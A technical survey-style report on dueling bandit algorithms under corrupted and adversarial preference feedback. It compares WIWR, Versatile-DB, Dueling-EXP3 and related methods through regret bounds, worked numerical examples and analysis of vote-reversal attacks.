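The corruption term equals the largest possible regret at C = 200, even without its logarithm. With the logarithm, it reaches that maximum at 67 reversals. The proof's constants make the bound weaker still, since 256KC/Δmin exceeds 200,000 at C = 8. The term for chance errors is ten times the maximum even without corruption, so the theorem guarantees nothing for this run at any C.

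Longer runs help with chance errors but not with a steady rate of fraud. With equal gaps, the corruption term stays below the maximum regret only while C is less than 2Δ²T/K². In this example, that limit is one reversed result per 5,000 rounds, however long the run. With 100 arms, it would be one in 500,000. Saha and Gaillard make the related criticism that the bound grows more slowly than T only when C is small compared with ΔminT/K².

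The algorithm itself is also slow to start. Here λ is about 32,000. All the estimated gaps start at 1/2, so every arm is due 4λ turns and the first epoch lasts 40λ rounds, or about 1.3 million. The run ends before WIWR has computed a single estimate. (The paper's lemma on epoch lengths would cap the first epoch at 10λ, about 320,000 rounds, which is correct only if the estimates start at 1. In that case the run ends during the second epoch, and WIWR still draws all ten arms equally often.)

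Over the million rounds, the challenger is a losing arm nine times out of ten, which adds 0.09 to the regret each round, or about 90,000 in total, even with no corrupted votes. Drawing both arms at random would give 180,000, and the log T rate of the best algorithms gives around 1,240, ignoring constants. WIWR finds the winner quickly here but takes far too long to act on it. By a rough calculation, it settles on X as the anchor after about a thousand rounds, but for the rest of the run it keeps choosing challengers as if it had no data on them.

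It would keep doing so well past the first epoch. The estimates cannot fall below 1/2 after the first epoch, 1/4 after the second or 1/8 after the third, all larger than the true gap of 0.1. WIWR cannot tell the losing arms from X until the fourth epoch, and by then nearly 30 million rounds have passed.

The damage from fraud, however, looks much smaller than the bound allows. Suppose the adversary spends 200 reversals on the results between X and Y while Y is the anchor. WIWR draws X one time in ten, so about 20 reversals reach the learner. X then needs about 200 honest duels to recover, which take about 2,000 rounds, and Y adds 0.1 to the regret in each. The extra regret is about 200, or one unit per reversed result, whereas the corruption term allows 200,000. Drawing X rarely slows its recovery but also wastes most of the adversary's reversals, and these two effects cancel. The proof takes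 the worst case of each separately. This estimate covers only one simple attack in the first epoch, and a cleverer adversary could do more damage by distorting later gap estimates, as in the BARBAR example.

The theorem is therefore best read as a result about what is possible in principle, not as a guide to how WIWR would perform on a website with a million visitors. An engineer who wanted to use WIWR would replace the 2304 with a much smaller number, and the proof would no longer apply. Agarwal and colleagues report no simulations that could show how such a version behaves, and Saha and Gaillard left WIWR out when they tested dueling algorithms on falsified votes.

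### What Agarwal and colleagues left open

No algorithm can avoid a loss of order C, but WIWR's bound multiplies C by K²/Δmin. Agarwal and colleagues ask whether the dependence on Δmin is inevitable, and whether a stronger lower bound could prove it. That seemed possible because dueling bandits are a harder setting than ordinary bandits. A year later, Saha and Gaillard showed that the dependence is avoidable for expected regret, proving a bound with neither K² nor 1/Δmin on the corruption term. WIWR's guarantee instead bounds the regret of a single run with probability 1 − δ.

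They also ask whether more orderly preferences would reduce the harm from corruption. WIWR assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, but many dueling algorithms assume more. In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, for example, each arm has a strength and wins in proportion to it. Under that model, a duel between Y and Z carries information about X, because all the arms' strengths lie on one scale. An algorithm could then learn from the rounds that WIWR's proof counts as corrupted. But an adversary could then also mislead the learner about X by falsifying the results of duels between losing arms.

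They leave open the case without a Condorcet winner, where the alternatives they name include Copeland winners, the arms that beat the most others. Every preference matrix has at least one Copeland winner, but it may lose to some arms. WIWR's majority rule depends on the best arm eventually outvoting every opponent, so a Copeland winner could repeatedly lose the anchor position even if no feedback were corrupted.

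## One algorithm for fixed, corrupted and adversarial preferences

WIWR needs an anchor, growing epochs and a separate estimate of every gap, and its regret bound still grows by about K²/Δmin for each false result. Saha and Gaillard's Versatile-DB has a much simpler design, and its bound grows by 2 per false result. It runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other. With the same settings, it also has regret of order √(KT) when an adversary picks new preferences every round. An algorithm is called best-of-both-worlds if it has near-optimal regret for both fixed and adversarial preferences without advance information about which kind applies.

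### One bandit algorithm for each side of the duel

One copy picks the arm for the left slot and the other independently picks the arm for the right slot. After the vote, the copy whose arm lost gets a loss of 1 and the other gets a loss of 0. If both copies picked the same arm, each gets a loss of 1/2. Each copy is therefore solving an ordinary bandit problem.

Ailon, Karnin and Joachims proposed this scheme in 2014 under the name Sparring. They assumed that every arm i has a utility uᵢ and that arm i beats arm j with probability (1 + uᵢ − uⱼ)/2. Saha and Gaillard showed that Sparring also works for any preference matrix with a Condorcet winner.

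It works because the dueling regret is the average of the two copies' regrets. Saha and Gaillard define the regret of a round as half the sum of the two chosen arms' gaps. A copy's own regret is its loss minus the loss it would have had with the winner X in its slot and the same opponent. Suppose the left copy picks arm a and the right copy picks arm b:

- The left copy's expected loss is P(b, a). With X in its slot, the loss would have been P(b, X) = 1/2 − Δ(b).
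- The right copy's expected loss is P(a, b). With X in its slot, the loss would have been P(a, X) = 1/2 − Δ(a).

The two actual losses add up to 1, because exactly one arm loses, and the two hypothetical losses add up to 1 − Δ(a) − Δ(b). The copies' regrets therefore add up to Δ(a) + Δ(b), which is twice the dueling regret.

P(a, b) has dropped out, which matters because the Condorcet condition doesn't limit it when a and b are both losing arms. Suppose X beats Y and Z 60% of the time each, and Y beats Z 90% of the time. If the left copy shows Y and the right copy shows Z, the left copy's expected loss is 0.1. X would have lost to Z 40% of the time, so the left copy's regret is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. The right copy's regret is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The average is 0.1, which is correct because both arms have gaps of 0.1, although neither copy's regret matches its own arm's gap.

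The calculation also holds when the preference matrix changes every round, so any worst-case bound for the ordinary algorithm also applies to duels. Saha and Gaillard add that a single copy of the algorithm can draw both arms from the same distribution and average the two loss estimates, with the same guarantee. They expect this version to do better in practice because the two sides share information.

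### Why the copies cannot be standard bandit algorithms

Each copy's losses depend on which arms the other copy picks. Early on, the right copy often shows Z, so the left copy's arms win easily. Later the right copy mostly shows X, and the left copy's arms all lose more often. With utilities, this shift leaves the difference between two arms' losses fixed, but with an arbitrary matrix the difference changes too.

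Algorithms that assume fixed average rewards can fail badly on such a problem. Zimmert and Seldin (2018) simulated an ordinary bandit where the best arm always had an advantage of Δ, but the losses of all the arms jumped together between high and low. Each phase lasted 1.6 times as long as the one before. Two classical algorithms, UCB1 and Thompson sampling, had almost linear regret in runs of up to ten million rounds. Their own algorithm, Tsallis-INF, was almost unaffected. With fixed average losses, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, and the best version of Tsallis-INF was close behind. Versatile-DB uses a plainer version, which came third.

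### How Tsallis-INF chooses an arm

Each copy of Tsallis-INF keeps an estimate L̂ᵢ of the total loss arm i would have had if the copy had always played it. The copy observes only the loss of the arm it played, so it uses importance weighting: it divides that loss by the probability with which it chose the arm and records zero for all the others. For example, suppose a copy plays Y with probability 1% in a round where Y would lose. The estimate for Y rises by 100 if the copy plays Y and by 0 otherwise, so it rises by 1 on average, which is the correct amount.

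Always playing the arm with the lowest estimate would make the next choice predictable, so the algorithm also has a term that favours spreading the choices, called a regulariser. In round t it chooses the probabilities w₁, …, w_K that minimise

Σ wᵢL̂ᵢ − 2√t Σ √wᵢ.

The second sum is a form of Tsallis entropy, which is largest when all the probabilities are equal. The solution is

wᵢ = t / (L̂ᵢ − x)²,

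where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Saha and Gaillard print the regulariser with a different sign and scale. The form here is the one for which Zimmert and Seldin state their bounds.)

The square gives the right amount of exploration. After t uncorrupted rounds, Y's estimated total is about Δt above X's, so the copy plays Y with probability about t/(Δt)² = 1/(Δ²t). For Δ = 0.1, this is 1% in round 10,000 and 0.01% in round one million. Adding these probabilities over the run gives about log T/Δ² plays of Y. Each play adds Δ to the regret, so the total regret is about log T/Δ, which is the optimal rate. Zimmert and Seldin show that other powers of wᵢ reach this rate only if the regulariser is tuned using the unknown gaps.

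Versatile-DB needs no gap estimates and takes neither T nor C as an input. No arm's probability reaches zero, so false results cannot permanently remove an arm, just as in WIWR.

### The self-bounding condition

A single expression leads to both the √(KT) bound and the log T bound. Zimmert and Seldin prove that for any sequence of losses the regret of Tsallis-INF is at most, up to smaller terms,

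Σₜ Σᵢ 2√(wₜ,ᵢ/t),

where wₜ,ᵢ is the average probability of playing arm i in round t. With K arms, the sum of √wᵢ is largest when every arm has probability 1/K, and then it equals √K. Adding 2√(K/t) over T rounds gives 4√(KT).

To reach that worst case, the learner has to keep playing all the arms equally often until the end. If one arm is better than the others by a fixed gap, this costs it regret in proportion to T, which the √(KT) bound rules out. The worst case therefore cannot occur when the gaps are fixed, and the proof turns this into a formula. With fixed preferences the regret R equals the sum of Δᵢwₜ,ᵢ over all rounds and arms. Writing R as 2R − R, and using the upper bound for 2R and the exact value for the subtracted R, gives

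R ≤ Σₜ Σᵢ (4√(wₜ,ᵢ/t) − Δᵢwₜ,ᵢ).

The square root dominates when the probability wₜ,ᵢ is small, and the subtracted term dominates when it is large. Each bracket is largest when wₜ,ᵢ = 4/(Δᵢ²t), where it equals 4/(Δᵢt). Summing over the rounds gives 4 log T/Δᵢ for each arm.

Zimmert and Seldin call the requirement that R is at least the sum of Δᵢwₜ,ᵢ, possibly minus a constant, the self-bounding condition. The best arm has a gap of zero, so nothing is subtracted for it and the trick does not work on it. They show that one such arm can be left out of the sum by slightly loosening the regret bound, but their method cannot leave out two. Their theorem therefore assumes a unique best arm, and a Condorcet winner is unique by definition. In their simulations, ties did no harm.

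For duels, Saha and Gaillard apply the condition to the average of the two copies. A separate condition for each copy would fail, since one copy's regret can be negative, as in the example with Y and Z. The result is two bounds on Versatile-DB's expected regret. For any sequence of preference matrices it is at most

4√(KT) + 1,

and for a fixed matrix with a Condorcet winner it is at most

Σ (4 log T + 12)/Δₖ + 4 log T + 1/Δmin + (3/2)√K + 8,

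where the sum runs over the losing arms.

Saha and Gaillard describe the second bound as the first for general Condorcet preferences with neither a factor of K² nor a term in 1/Δmin². Their paper also contains a direct method that compares all remaining pairs in turn and eliminates the losers. With ten arms, gaps of 0.1, a million rounds and a failure probability of 5%, the bound for this method is about 34,000, compared with about 6,100 for Versatile-DB. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) covers both Borda scores and rounds that compare more than two arms.

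### Corruption weakens the condition by C

Corruption fits into this proof with very little change. Let R be the regret under the true preferences and R̃ the regret under the corrupted ones, both measured against the true winner X. C again counts only the reversed results in X's pairs, and each of them can lower the corrupted regret by at most 1, so

R̃ ≥ R − C = Σₜ Σᵢ Δᵢwₜ,ᵢ − C.

This is the self-bounding condition with C subtracted. The algorithm receives the corrupted votes, so the upper bound applies to R̃, and the same steps as before give the honest-case bound plus C. The true regret is at most R̃ + C, so the final bound is the honest-case bound plus 2C. One C arises because false results weaken the argument that the learner must stop playing bad arms, and the other because the learner is judged by the true preferences but receives only the corrupted votes.

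The bound for arbitrary preferences also applies to R̃, so the true regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1 + C. Saha and Gaillard don't state this bound, but it follows from their results.

Both bounds hold for the same run, so the guarantee is the smaller of the two. With K = 10, all gaps equal to 0.1 and a million rounds, the bounds are about 6,100 + 2C and 12,650 + C. The largest possible regret in this example is 100,000, because comparing two suboptimal arms adds 0.1 per round under Saha and Gaillard's definition.

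| Reversed results in the winner's pairs, C | Fixed-winner bound, 6,100 + 2C | Any-preferences bound, 12,650 + C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,100 | 12,650 |
| 1,000 | 8,100 | 13,650 |
| 6,500 | 19,100 | 19,150 |
| 20,000 | 46,100 | 32,650 |
| 50,000 | above the maximum | 62,650 |

The bounds cross near C = 6,500. To make X look worse than all nine rivals by 0.1, an adversary must reverse an average of 0.2 results per pair in each round, or 1.8 in total. At that rate, C reaches 6,500 after about 3,600 rounds. Past that point, assuming a fixed winner no longer improves the guarantee. The algorithm follows the same rule throughout.

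On the same problem, each reversed result adds at least 1,000 to WIWR's bound. It adds 2 to Versatile-DB's bound, or 4 in Agarwal and colleagues' units. No algorithm can avoid a loss of order C, so only the constant can still improve.

Zimmert and Seldin's proof already gives part of that improvement by subtracting only a fraction λ of the self-bounding condition. Let S be the sum of (4 log T + 12)/Δₖ. The bound on the corrupted regret is then roughly S/λ + λC, and the best λ reduces it to about 2√(SC) once C is larger than S. The true regret is therefore at most about C + 2√(SC). Saha and Gaillard state only the case λ = 1. Using the best λ hardly matters for a million rounds, because the √(KT) bound becomes the smaller one at almost the same C. For a hundred million rounds and C = 100,000, it lowers the guarantee from about 208,000 to about 156,000.

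Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, tighten the corrupted-regret bound further for ordinary bandits. They replace a log T factor with the logarithm of a smaller quantity, which shrinks as C grows. When C is large, this lowers the bound by a factor of about √(log T/log(T/C)), and the bound then rises to √(KT) smoothly, without a kink. With ten arms, gaps of 0.1, a million rounds and no corruption, the logarithm falls from 13.8 to 7.0. The whole bound falls only from about 5,430 to 5,070, because most of it comes from a separate 28K log T term that doesn't change. Their method applies to any algorithm whose regret has a bound of the form Σ√(w/t), which suggests that it would extend to Versatile-DB, but they don't cover duels.

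### The bounds hold on average, not for every run

These bounds all concern expected regret, so Versatile-DB could satisfy them while having low regret in most runs and very high regret in a few. Importance weighting makes this a real concern. Zimmert and Seldin calculate that when a copy plays a losing arm at the ideal rate, the random error in that arm's estimated total loss is about as large as the difference the copy must detect.

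A better proof cannot fully remove this limit. Auer and Chiang (2016) show in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* that an algorithm with regret of order log T under fixed rewards cannot also keep its regret near √T with high probability when an adversary chooses the rewards.

Their proof uses an ordinary bandit with two arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, and arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/8 and otherwise 0. The proof divides the run into phases, each three times as long as the last, so the number of phases grows like log T. A learner with log T regret can play arm 2 only about log T times in total, so in some phase it plays arm 2 only a fixed number of times, however long the phase is. From that phase on, the adversary raises arm 2's chance of a reward to 5/8. If the few plays of arm 2 go badly, the learner doesn't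 detect the change and loses 1/8 per round for the whole phase. The earlier phases together last only half as long, so the learner's gains from arm 1 in them cannot make up for this loss.

A learner that explores at the rate 1/(Δ²t) plays arm 2 about 70 times in such a phase, whether the phase lasts a thousand rounds or a billion. By a rough calculation, 70 plays at 5/8 look like plays at 3/8 about one time in ten thousand. This chance doesn't shrink as the run gets longer, but the loss grows in proportion to the length of the phase. Expected regret can still be low because in other runs the learner detects the change in time and earns more than either arm would have earned alone. This negative regret cancels the rare large losses.

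Saha and Gaillard say that the obstacle extends to dueling bandits. WIWR's guarantee is consistent with this because it holds with high probability but doesn't cover preferences that an adversary chooses every round. The obstacle can be avoided with a fairly small increase in regret. Auer and Chiang note that a 2012 algorithm by Bubeck and Slivkins has near-√T regret with high probability against an adversary, and its regret under fixed rewards is of order (log T)² instead of log T. A platform that runs its learner only once might reasonably accept the higher regret under fixed rewards in exchange for the high-probability guarantee.

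### A strong adversary waits for the rare draw

The bounds also assume a weak adversary, though Saha and Gaillard do not state this explicitly. The assumption is needed because an importance-weighted estimate is correct on average only if the result is determined before the copy draws its arm.

Suppose the left copy plays Y with probability 1%, and X is in the right slot. A weak adversary who wants Y to look better reverses a loss of Y before the draw. The reversal has a 1% chance of reaching the learner, in which case it lowers Y's estimated loss by 100, so the average reduction is 1. A strong adversary waits until the copy has drawn Y and lost, then reverses the result, which lowers the estimate by 100 every time. The less likely the copy is to play an arm, the more each false result changes that arm's estimated loss.

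The bound for honest votes shows how much damage this does. Suppose there are only X and Y, with Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, and a strong adversary applies the usual disguise, reversing one in three of X's wins over Y. Versatile-DB then behaves as if Y were the winner, and its bound for honest votes, about 750, applies with X and Y swapped. Each showing of X adds 0.05 to the regret in this swapped problem, so X can appear at most about 15,000 times on average in two million slots.

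The adversary reverses a fifth of the duels between X and Y, so it needs at most 3,000 reversals. Substituting average losses into the formula for wᵢ and ignoring estimation noise gives a figure closer to 280. Y fills nearly all the other slots, and the true regret is about 99,000 out of a possible 100,000. If the guarantee covered strong adversaries and C counted received labels, it would limit regret to about 6,750 for 3,000 reversals. A weak adversary needs about 200,000 reversals for the same effect because it has to act in every round.

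This calculation relies only on Versatile-DB's low regret under honest votes, so the same attack works on WIWR and every other algorithm with log T regret.

### Random flips keep the winner in place

Saha and Gaillard tested Versatile-DB on simulated votes with ten arms, averaging each result over 20 runs. They compared it with RUCB, RMED, REX3 (an algorithm for adversarial duels with utilities) and a Thompson sampling method for duels. For the corrupted tests, they reversed each vote with probability 20% or 40%. Regret rose for all five algorithms as the share of reversed votes grew, and Versatile-DB had the lowest regret throughout.

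The flips in these tests are random, and they do much less harm than targeted ones. If X beats a rival with probability 1/2 + Δ and a fraction q of all votes is reversed at random, X appears to win with probability

(1/2 + Δ)(1 − q) + (1/2 − Δ)q = 1/2 + (1 − 2q)Δ.

Flipping each vote with probability q multiplies every gap by 1 − 2q, which is 0.6 for 20% flips and 0.2 for 40%. As long as q is below 1/2, X remains the Condorcet winner. The flipped votes are then equivalent to honest votes with smaller gaps, so any algorithm that works on honest votes will eventually solve the problem.

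A targeted adversary can do far more damage with the same number of reversals. Reversing one in three of X's wins changes 20% of the votes on average, as many as the milder random flips, but makes Y the apparent winner.

| What happens to the votes between X and Y | Share of votes reversed | X's apparent win rate | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | X |
| Random flips | 20% | 56% | X |
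| Random flips | 40% | 52% | X |
| Reversal of one in three of X's wins | 20% | 40% | Y |

The corruption bound is uninformative for these experiments. With ten arms, 20% random flips amount to 1.8 reversals per round in the winner's pairs, so 2C is 3.6 million after a million rounds. The honest-case bound with smaller gaps is much more informative. With flip probability q, the copies need 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many plays to rule out an arm. The main term of the regret is therefore about 2.8 times as large for 20% flips and 25 times as large for 40% flips, but it still grows only like log T.

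The corrupted tests also use two unusual sets of preferences, both following the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. In one, three of the ten arms share the top strength, so there is no Condorcet winner and Versatile-DB's log T bound does not apply. In the other, the strengths fall in equal steps from 1 to 0.1, and the best arm beats the second-best only 52.6% of the time. Telling those two arms apart takes on the order of 1,400 duels if no votes are flipped, 4,000 if 20% are flipped and 36,000 if 40% are flipped.

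These tests therefore measure how quickly an algorithm learns from noisy votes, and Versatile-DB does well on that measure. They can't show whether it resists an adversary better than RUCB or RMED, which a few hundred well-chosen reversals defeat. A test of robustness would reverse only the winner's victories. It would also run each attack twice, once with an adversary that commits to its reversals before the algorithm draws a pair and once with an adversary that sees the pair first, because Versatile-DB's guarantee covers only the first kind.

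## Preferences that change and winners defined by average score

Versatile-DB's log T bound, and the corruption bound built on it, require a Condorcet winner. There is none if X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 60% of the time. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* that basketball results can form such a cycle. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* gives the search-ranking dataset MSLR-WEB10k as an example with no Condorcet winner.

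The assumption is harder still to justify when preferences change. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, argue that a Condorcet winner in every round would force the adversary to keep favouring one arm, which defeats the purpose of modelling change. They use the Borda score instead. In round t, arm i has the score

bₜ(i) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ Pₜ(i, j),

where the sum runs over the other arms. The Borda winner i* is the arm with the highest total score over the run. The Borda regret of a round is bₜ(i*) minus the average score of the two arms shown. Every set of preferences has a Borda winner, although arms can tie. In the cycle above all three answers score 0.5, so the learner loses nothing whichever it shows.

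### When the two winners differ

An arm can beat every rival narrowly and still have a lower average than an arm that wins one duel by a wide margin.

| | against X | against Y | against Z | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **Y** | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| **Z** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

X is the Condorcet winner and Y is the Borda winner. A learner that settles on X has no Condorcet regret, but its Borda regret grows by 0.15 per round.

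*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* argues for the Borda winner in such cases, because it can reflect the preferences better and is less sensitive to estimation errors. In the table, X beats each of the other answers by a margin of five points, but Y's average score is fifteen points higher than X's. However, the Borda winner also depends on which other answers are included. Without Z, X would win, so a site could change its "best" answer by adding a poor one that Y beats easily.

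The two winners are the same under strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k by at least the larger of the two margins. The three answers at the start of this report satisfy this condition, and X wins by both definitions.

### Why useful duels are expensive

Saha and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee Borda regret below the order of K^(1/3)T^(2/3). Suppose five of ten arms are good and five are bad. A good arm beats a bad one 90% of the time, and arms in the same group are evenly matched. The good arms have Borda scores of about 0.72 and the bad ones 0.28. One good arm, the hidden winner, beats the bad arms slightly more often, with probability 0.9 + ε.

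A duel between two good arms adds almost nothing to the regret, but its result is a fair coin toss whichever arm is the winner. Only duels between a good arm and a bad one can reveal the winner, and each adds about 0.22 to the regret. Telling a win probability of 0.9 from 0.9 + ε takes on the order of 1/ε² duels per arm, or K/ε² in total. A learner that skips these duels will probably settle on the wrong good arm, which adds regret on the order of ε per round, or εT over the run. The adversary balances the two amounts of regret by choosing ε = (K/T)^(1/3), which makes both on the order of K^(1/3)T^(2/3).

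With ten arms and a million rounds, this comes to about 21,500, compared with 3,160 for √(KT). In an ordinary bandit, testing the arms that are hardest to tell apart adds the least regret, because each pull of a nearly optimal arm adds only ε. Here each test adds 0.22, however small ε becomes.

The adversary in this proof uses one fixed matrix, so the T^(2/3) rate doesn't come from changing preferences. Wu and colleagues also prove a T^(2/3) lower bound for fixed preferences, in a model where each pair of arms has known features.

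The T^(2/3) rate depends on counting both arms in the regret. If the learner plays arm i against a random opponent, i wins with probability equal to its Borda score, so the duel works like a pull in an ordinary bandit. Wu and colleagues note that regret of order √T follows if only arm i counts. When both arms count, the random opponent adds a constant amount of regret per round. Under weak regret, which counts only the better of the two arms, *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) proves a bound of order √(KT log K) against an adversary. Weak regret suits a site whose visitors take the better answer and ignore the other. If a bad answer does harm even next to a good one, T^(2/3) is the relevant rate.

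Utility-based preferences also avoid the extra regret. Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot's REX3 (2015) assumes that an adversary gives each arm a utility in every round and that an arm's chance of winning is linear in the difference between the two arms' utilities. Its regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. Under this assumption, a comparison gives direct information about both arms' utilities, whereas with an arbitrary preference matrix it gives information about only one of the K − 1 entries in each arm's average.

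### An algorithm that matches the lower bound

Saha and colleagues reach the T^(2/3) rate with Dueling-EXP3, which draws both arms independently from the same probabilities q. If the left arm i beats the right arm j, the algorithm adds 1/(K q(i) q(j)) to i's estimated total score, and otherwise it adds nothing. Dividing by q(j) corrects for the learner picking some opponents less often than others, so the average amount added each round equals i's chance of beating an opponent chosen uniformly at random.

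The probability of drawing an arm grows exponentially with its total, except that a fraction γ of draws is uniformly random. These random draws add up to about γT to the regret, but having fewer of them makes the estimates noisier. Choosing γ to balance the two effects gives a regret bound of 6(K log K)^(1/3)T^(2/3). With ten arms and a million rounds, γ is 2.8% and the bound is about 171,000. Drawing both arms at random would give a regret of about 222,000 on the ten-arm example above, so the guarantee is weak at this length. A variant that adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely played arms achieves the same rate with high probability.

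Saha and colleagues simulated preferences over 20 arms and averaged the results over 500 runs. In one test the Borda winner changed every 500 rounds, and in another every preference followed a random walk. Dueling-EXP3 had lower regret than REX3, which did better than random choice. The preferences didn't come from utilities, so REX3's guarantee did not apply. Both tests changed the true preferences but included no falsified votes.

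### A fixed gap under changing preferences

Saha and colleagues also study a case between fixed preferences and arbitrarily changing ones. The preference matrix may change every round, but at every point in the run one arm's average Borda score so far must exceed every other arm's by at least Δ. The learner isn't given Δ.

Borda-Confidence-Bound compares random pairs of arms until one arm's average score is the highest by more than the margins of error. It then pairs that arm with itself for the remaining rounds. Dropping bad arms earlier wouldn't help, because the random opponent adds constant regret each round anyway. With probability 1 − δ, the regret is at most 64(K/Δ²) log(2KT/δ), and the lower bound is of order K/Δ². Regret in an ordinary bandit is only about K/Δ. For ten arms and Δ = 0.1, K/Δ² is 1,000 and K/Δ is 100, before logarithms. With two arms, the extra regret disappears because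 each duel adds only Δ/2.

### Showing more than two arms at once

Some systems show several options and record only the one the visitor picks. Gajane (2024), in *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits*, proved that the Borda regret rate against an adversary in this setting is still K^(1/3)T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, a preprint of March 2026, seeks best-of-both-worlds algorithms for the same setting. Its model of the visitor's choice is equivalent to picking two of the m slots at random and having them duel.

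| | Condorcet winner | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | MetaDueling with Versatile-DB | SA-MiDEX |
| Regret, fixed preferences | Σ log T/Δᵢ | K² log KT + K log² T + Σ K log KT/Δᵢ² |
| Lower bound, fixed preferences | Σ log T/Δᵢ | Σ log T/Δᵢ² |
| Regret, adversarial preferences | √(KT) | K√(T log KT) + (K log K)^(1/3)T^(2/3) |
| Lower bound, adversarial preferences | √(KT) | K^(1/3)T^(2/3) |

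MetaDueling gets two arms from Versatile-DB and fills half the slots with copies of each. With four slots, a third of the possible pairs match an arm with its own copy. An arm that wins 60% of duels against the other therefore wins 56.7% of these votes, and the learner needs 2.25 times as many votes to detect its lead. This factor approaches four as the number of slots grows, so larger displays slow the method down. MetaDueling's bounds match the lower bounds up to constants, but its adversarial bound assumes that the same arm is the Condorcet winner in every round, so the adversary can change only the margins.

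SA-MiDEX first assumes that preferences are fixed. It plays every pair in turn to record baseline win rates, then compares arms against random opponents and eliminates those whose Borda scores are clearly lower. If a pair's later results drift too far from its baseline, SA-MiDEX switches permanently to an algorithm like Dueling-EXP3.

Its bound for fixed preferences is a factor of K above the lower bound because the algorithm uses a margin of error wide enough to cover each opponent's win rate separately. An arm's overall record against random opponents is enough to estimate its Borda score, and Borda-Confidence-Bound avoids the extra factor for ordinary duels. The adversarial bound is near the lower bound only in long runs. With ten arms, and ignoring constants, its K√(T log KT) term is the larger term up to about 12 million rounds.

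The proof of the adversarial bound also appears to have a gap. Once one arm is left, SA-MiDEX compares it with itself and checks other pairs only in occasional random rounds. The proof bounds the regret by the drift in the pairs that the algorithm compares, but an adversary can change the preferences in other pairs almost unobserved.

Suppose there are ten arms and a billion rounds. X's Borda score is 0.2 above every other arm's for the first third of the run, and then Y's is 0.2 above X's. The last two thirds contain only about 220 random checks, or roughly two per pair, but the alarm can't go off without at least 750 results from a single pair. SA-MiDEX would keep showing X and incur a regret of about 67 million. The bound, without its constants, gives about 4 million. A longer run wouldn't help, because the number of checks and the number required for an alarm both grow like log T.

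### What remains unproved for corrupted votes

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* contains no result on corruption between the stochastic and adversarial regimes. MetaDueling passes each vote on unchanged, so it probably inherits Versatile-DB's corruption bound, with the 2C term rising to at most 4C.

SA-MiDEX is fragile because it never switches back. With ten arms and a million rounds, its baseline uses 244 results for each ordered pair. If Y and Z are evenly matched, about 122 reversals make Y appear to win every time in the baseline. Later honest votes contradict this, and after about 2,000 more duels between the two, SA-MiDEX switches permanently. Its random exploration from then on causes regret of order T^(2/3), even if every later vote is honest. The number of reversals needed grows only in proportion to log T.

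Like every algorithm that commits permanently, Borda-Confidence-Bound cannot recover if corrupted votes make it settle on the wrong item. Suppose X beats each of nine evenly matched rivals, including Y, 60% of the time. With honest votes and δ = 0.05, the algorithm settles on X after about 257,000 rounds. A strong adversary can make it settle on Y after about 20,000 rounds and 1,000 reversals by reversing all of Y's losses in the left slot, the only slot the algorithm scores. The regret then reaches about 111,000 after a million rounds.

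Existing results imply a guarantee against an adversary that plans its reversals before the run. The falsified votes then amount to another sequence of preference matrices, so Dueling-EXP3's bound holds for the corrupted preferences. Reversing one result changes only two arms' scores, each by 1/(K − 1), so the true regret is higher by at most 2C/(K − 1), where C is the number of reversals over all pairs. With ten arms, 1,000 reversals add at most 222 to a bound of 171,000. The drawback is that the T^(2/3) term remains even when C is zero.

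As of October 2026, no published work appears to prove a bound like Versatile-DB's for the Borda winner, with K log T/Δ² for honest votes plus a term proportional to C. Linear utilities are an exception, because the Borda gap is then K/(K − 1) times the Condorcet gap and Versatile-DB's corruption bound carries over with that factor. For arbitrary preference matrices, the right size of the corruption term is unknown. A loss of order C is unavoidable with two arms, where the Borda and Condorcet winners coincide, but nobody seems to have worked out how this loss changes with K.

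In the most closely related recent work, *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025) study a different extension, in which the pair shown affects what happens next, as when a recommendation changes what a user wants. They prove that T^(2/3) remains the optimal regret rate against an adversary, and they leave fixed preferences and best-of-both-worlds guarantees in that model to future work.

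Dueling-EXP3's guarantee also doesn't cover strong adversaries, because it requires preferences fixed before the run. An adversary that waits for a rarely chosen pair can use one false result to raise an arm's estimated score by up to K/γ², or about 12,400 in the ten-arm example. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* describes the same obstacle in ordinary linear bandits, where corruption that depends on the chosen action cannot be treated as a change in the adversary's rewards and needs its own analysis.

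## Comparisons that depend on context

Versatile-DB and Dueling-EXP3 keep a separate estimate for every arm, so each arm has to appear many times before its estimate is useful. A system that answers a new question in every round rarely shows the same answer twice. Contextual dueling bandits handle this case by describing each option with a feature vector of d numbers. The learner estimates how much each feature matters, so a vote on one pair also helps it judge pairs that no visitor has seen.

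### Rewards on one scale

Di and colleagues, who presented their work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, use the following model. In each round the learner sees a context x, such as a question, and a set of options. Option a has a feature vector φ(x, a) of length at most 1. Its reward r(a) is the inner product of that vector with θ*, a vector of d unknown weights whose length is at most B. The link function σ then gives the probability of winning:

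P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The link function σ is increasing and satisfies σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so options with equal rewards each win half the time. The most common choice is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

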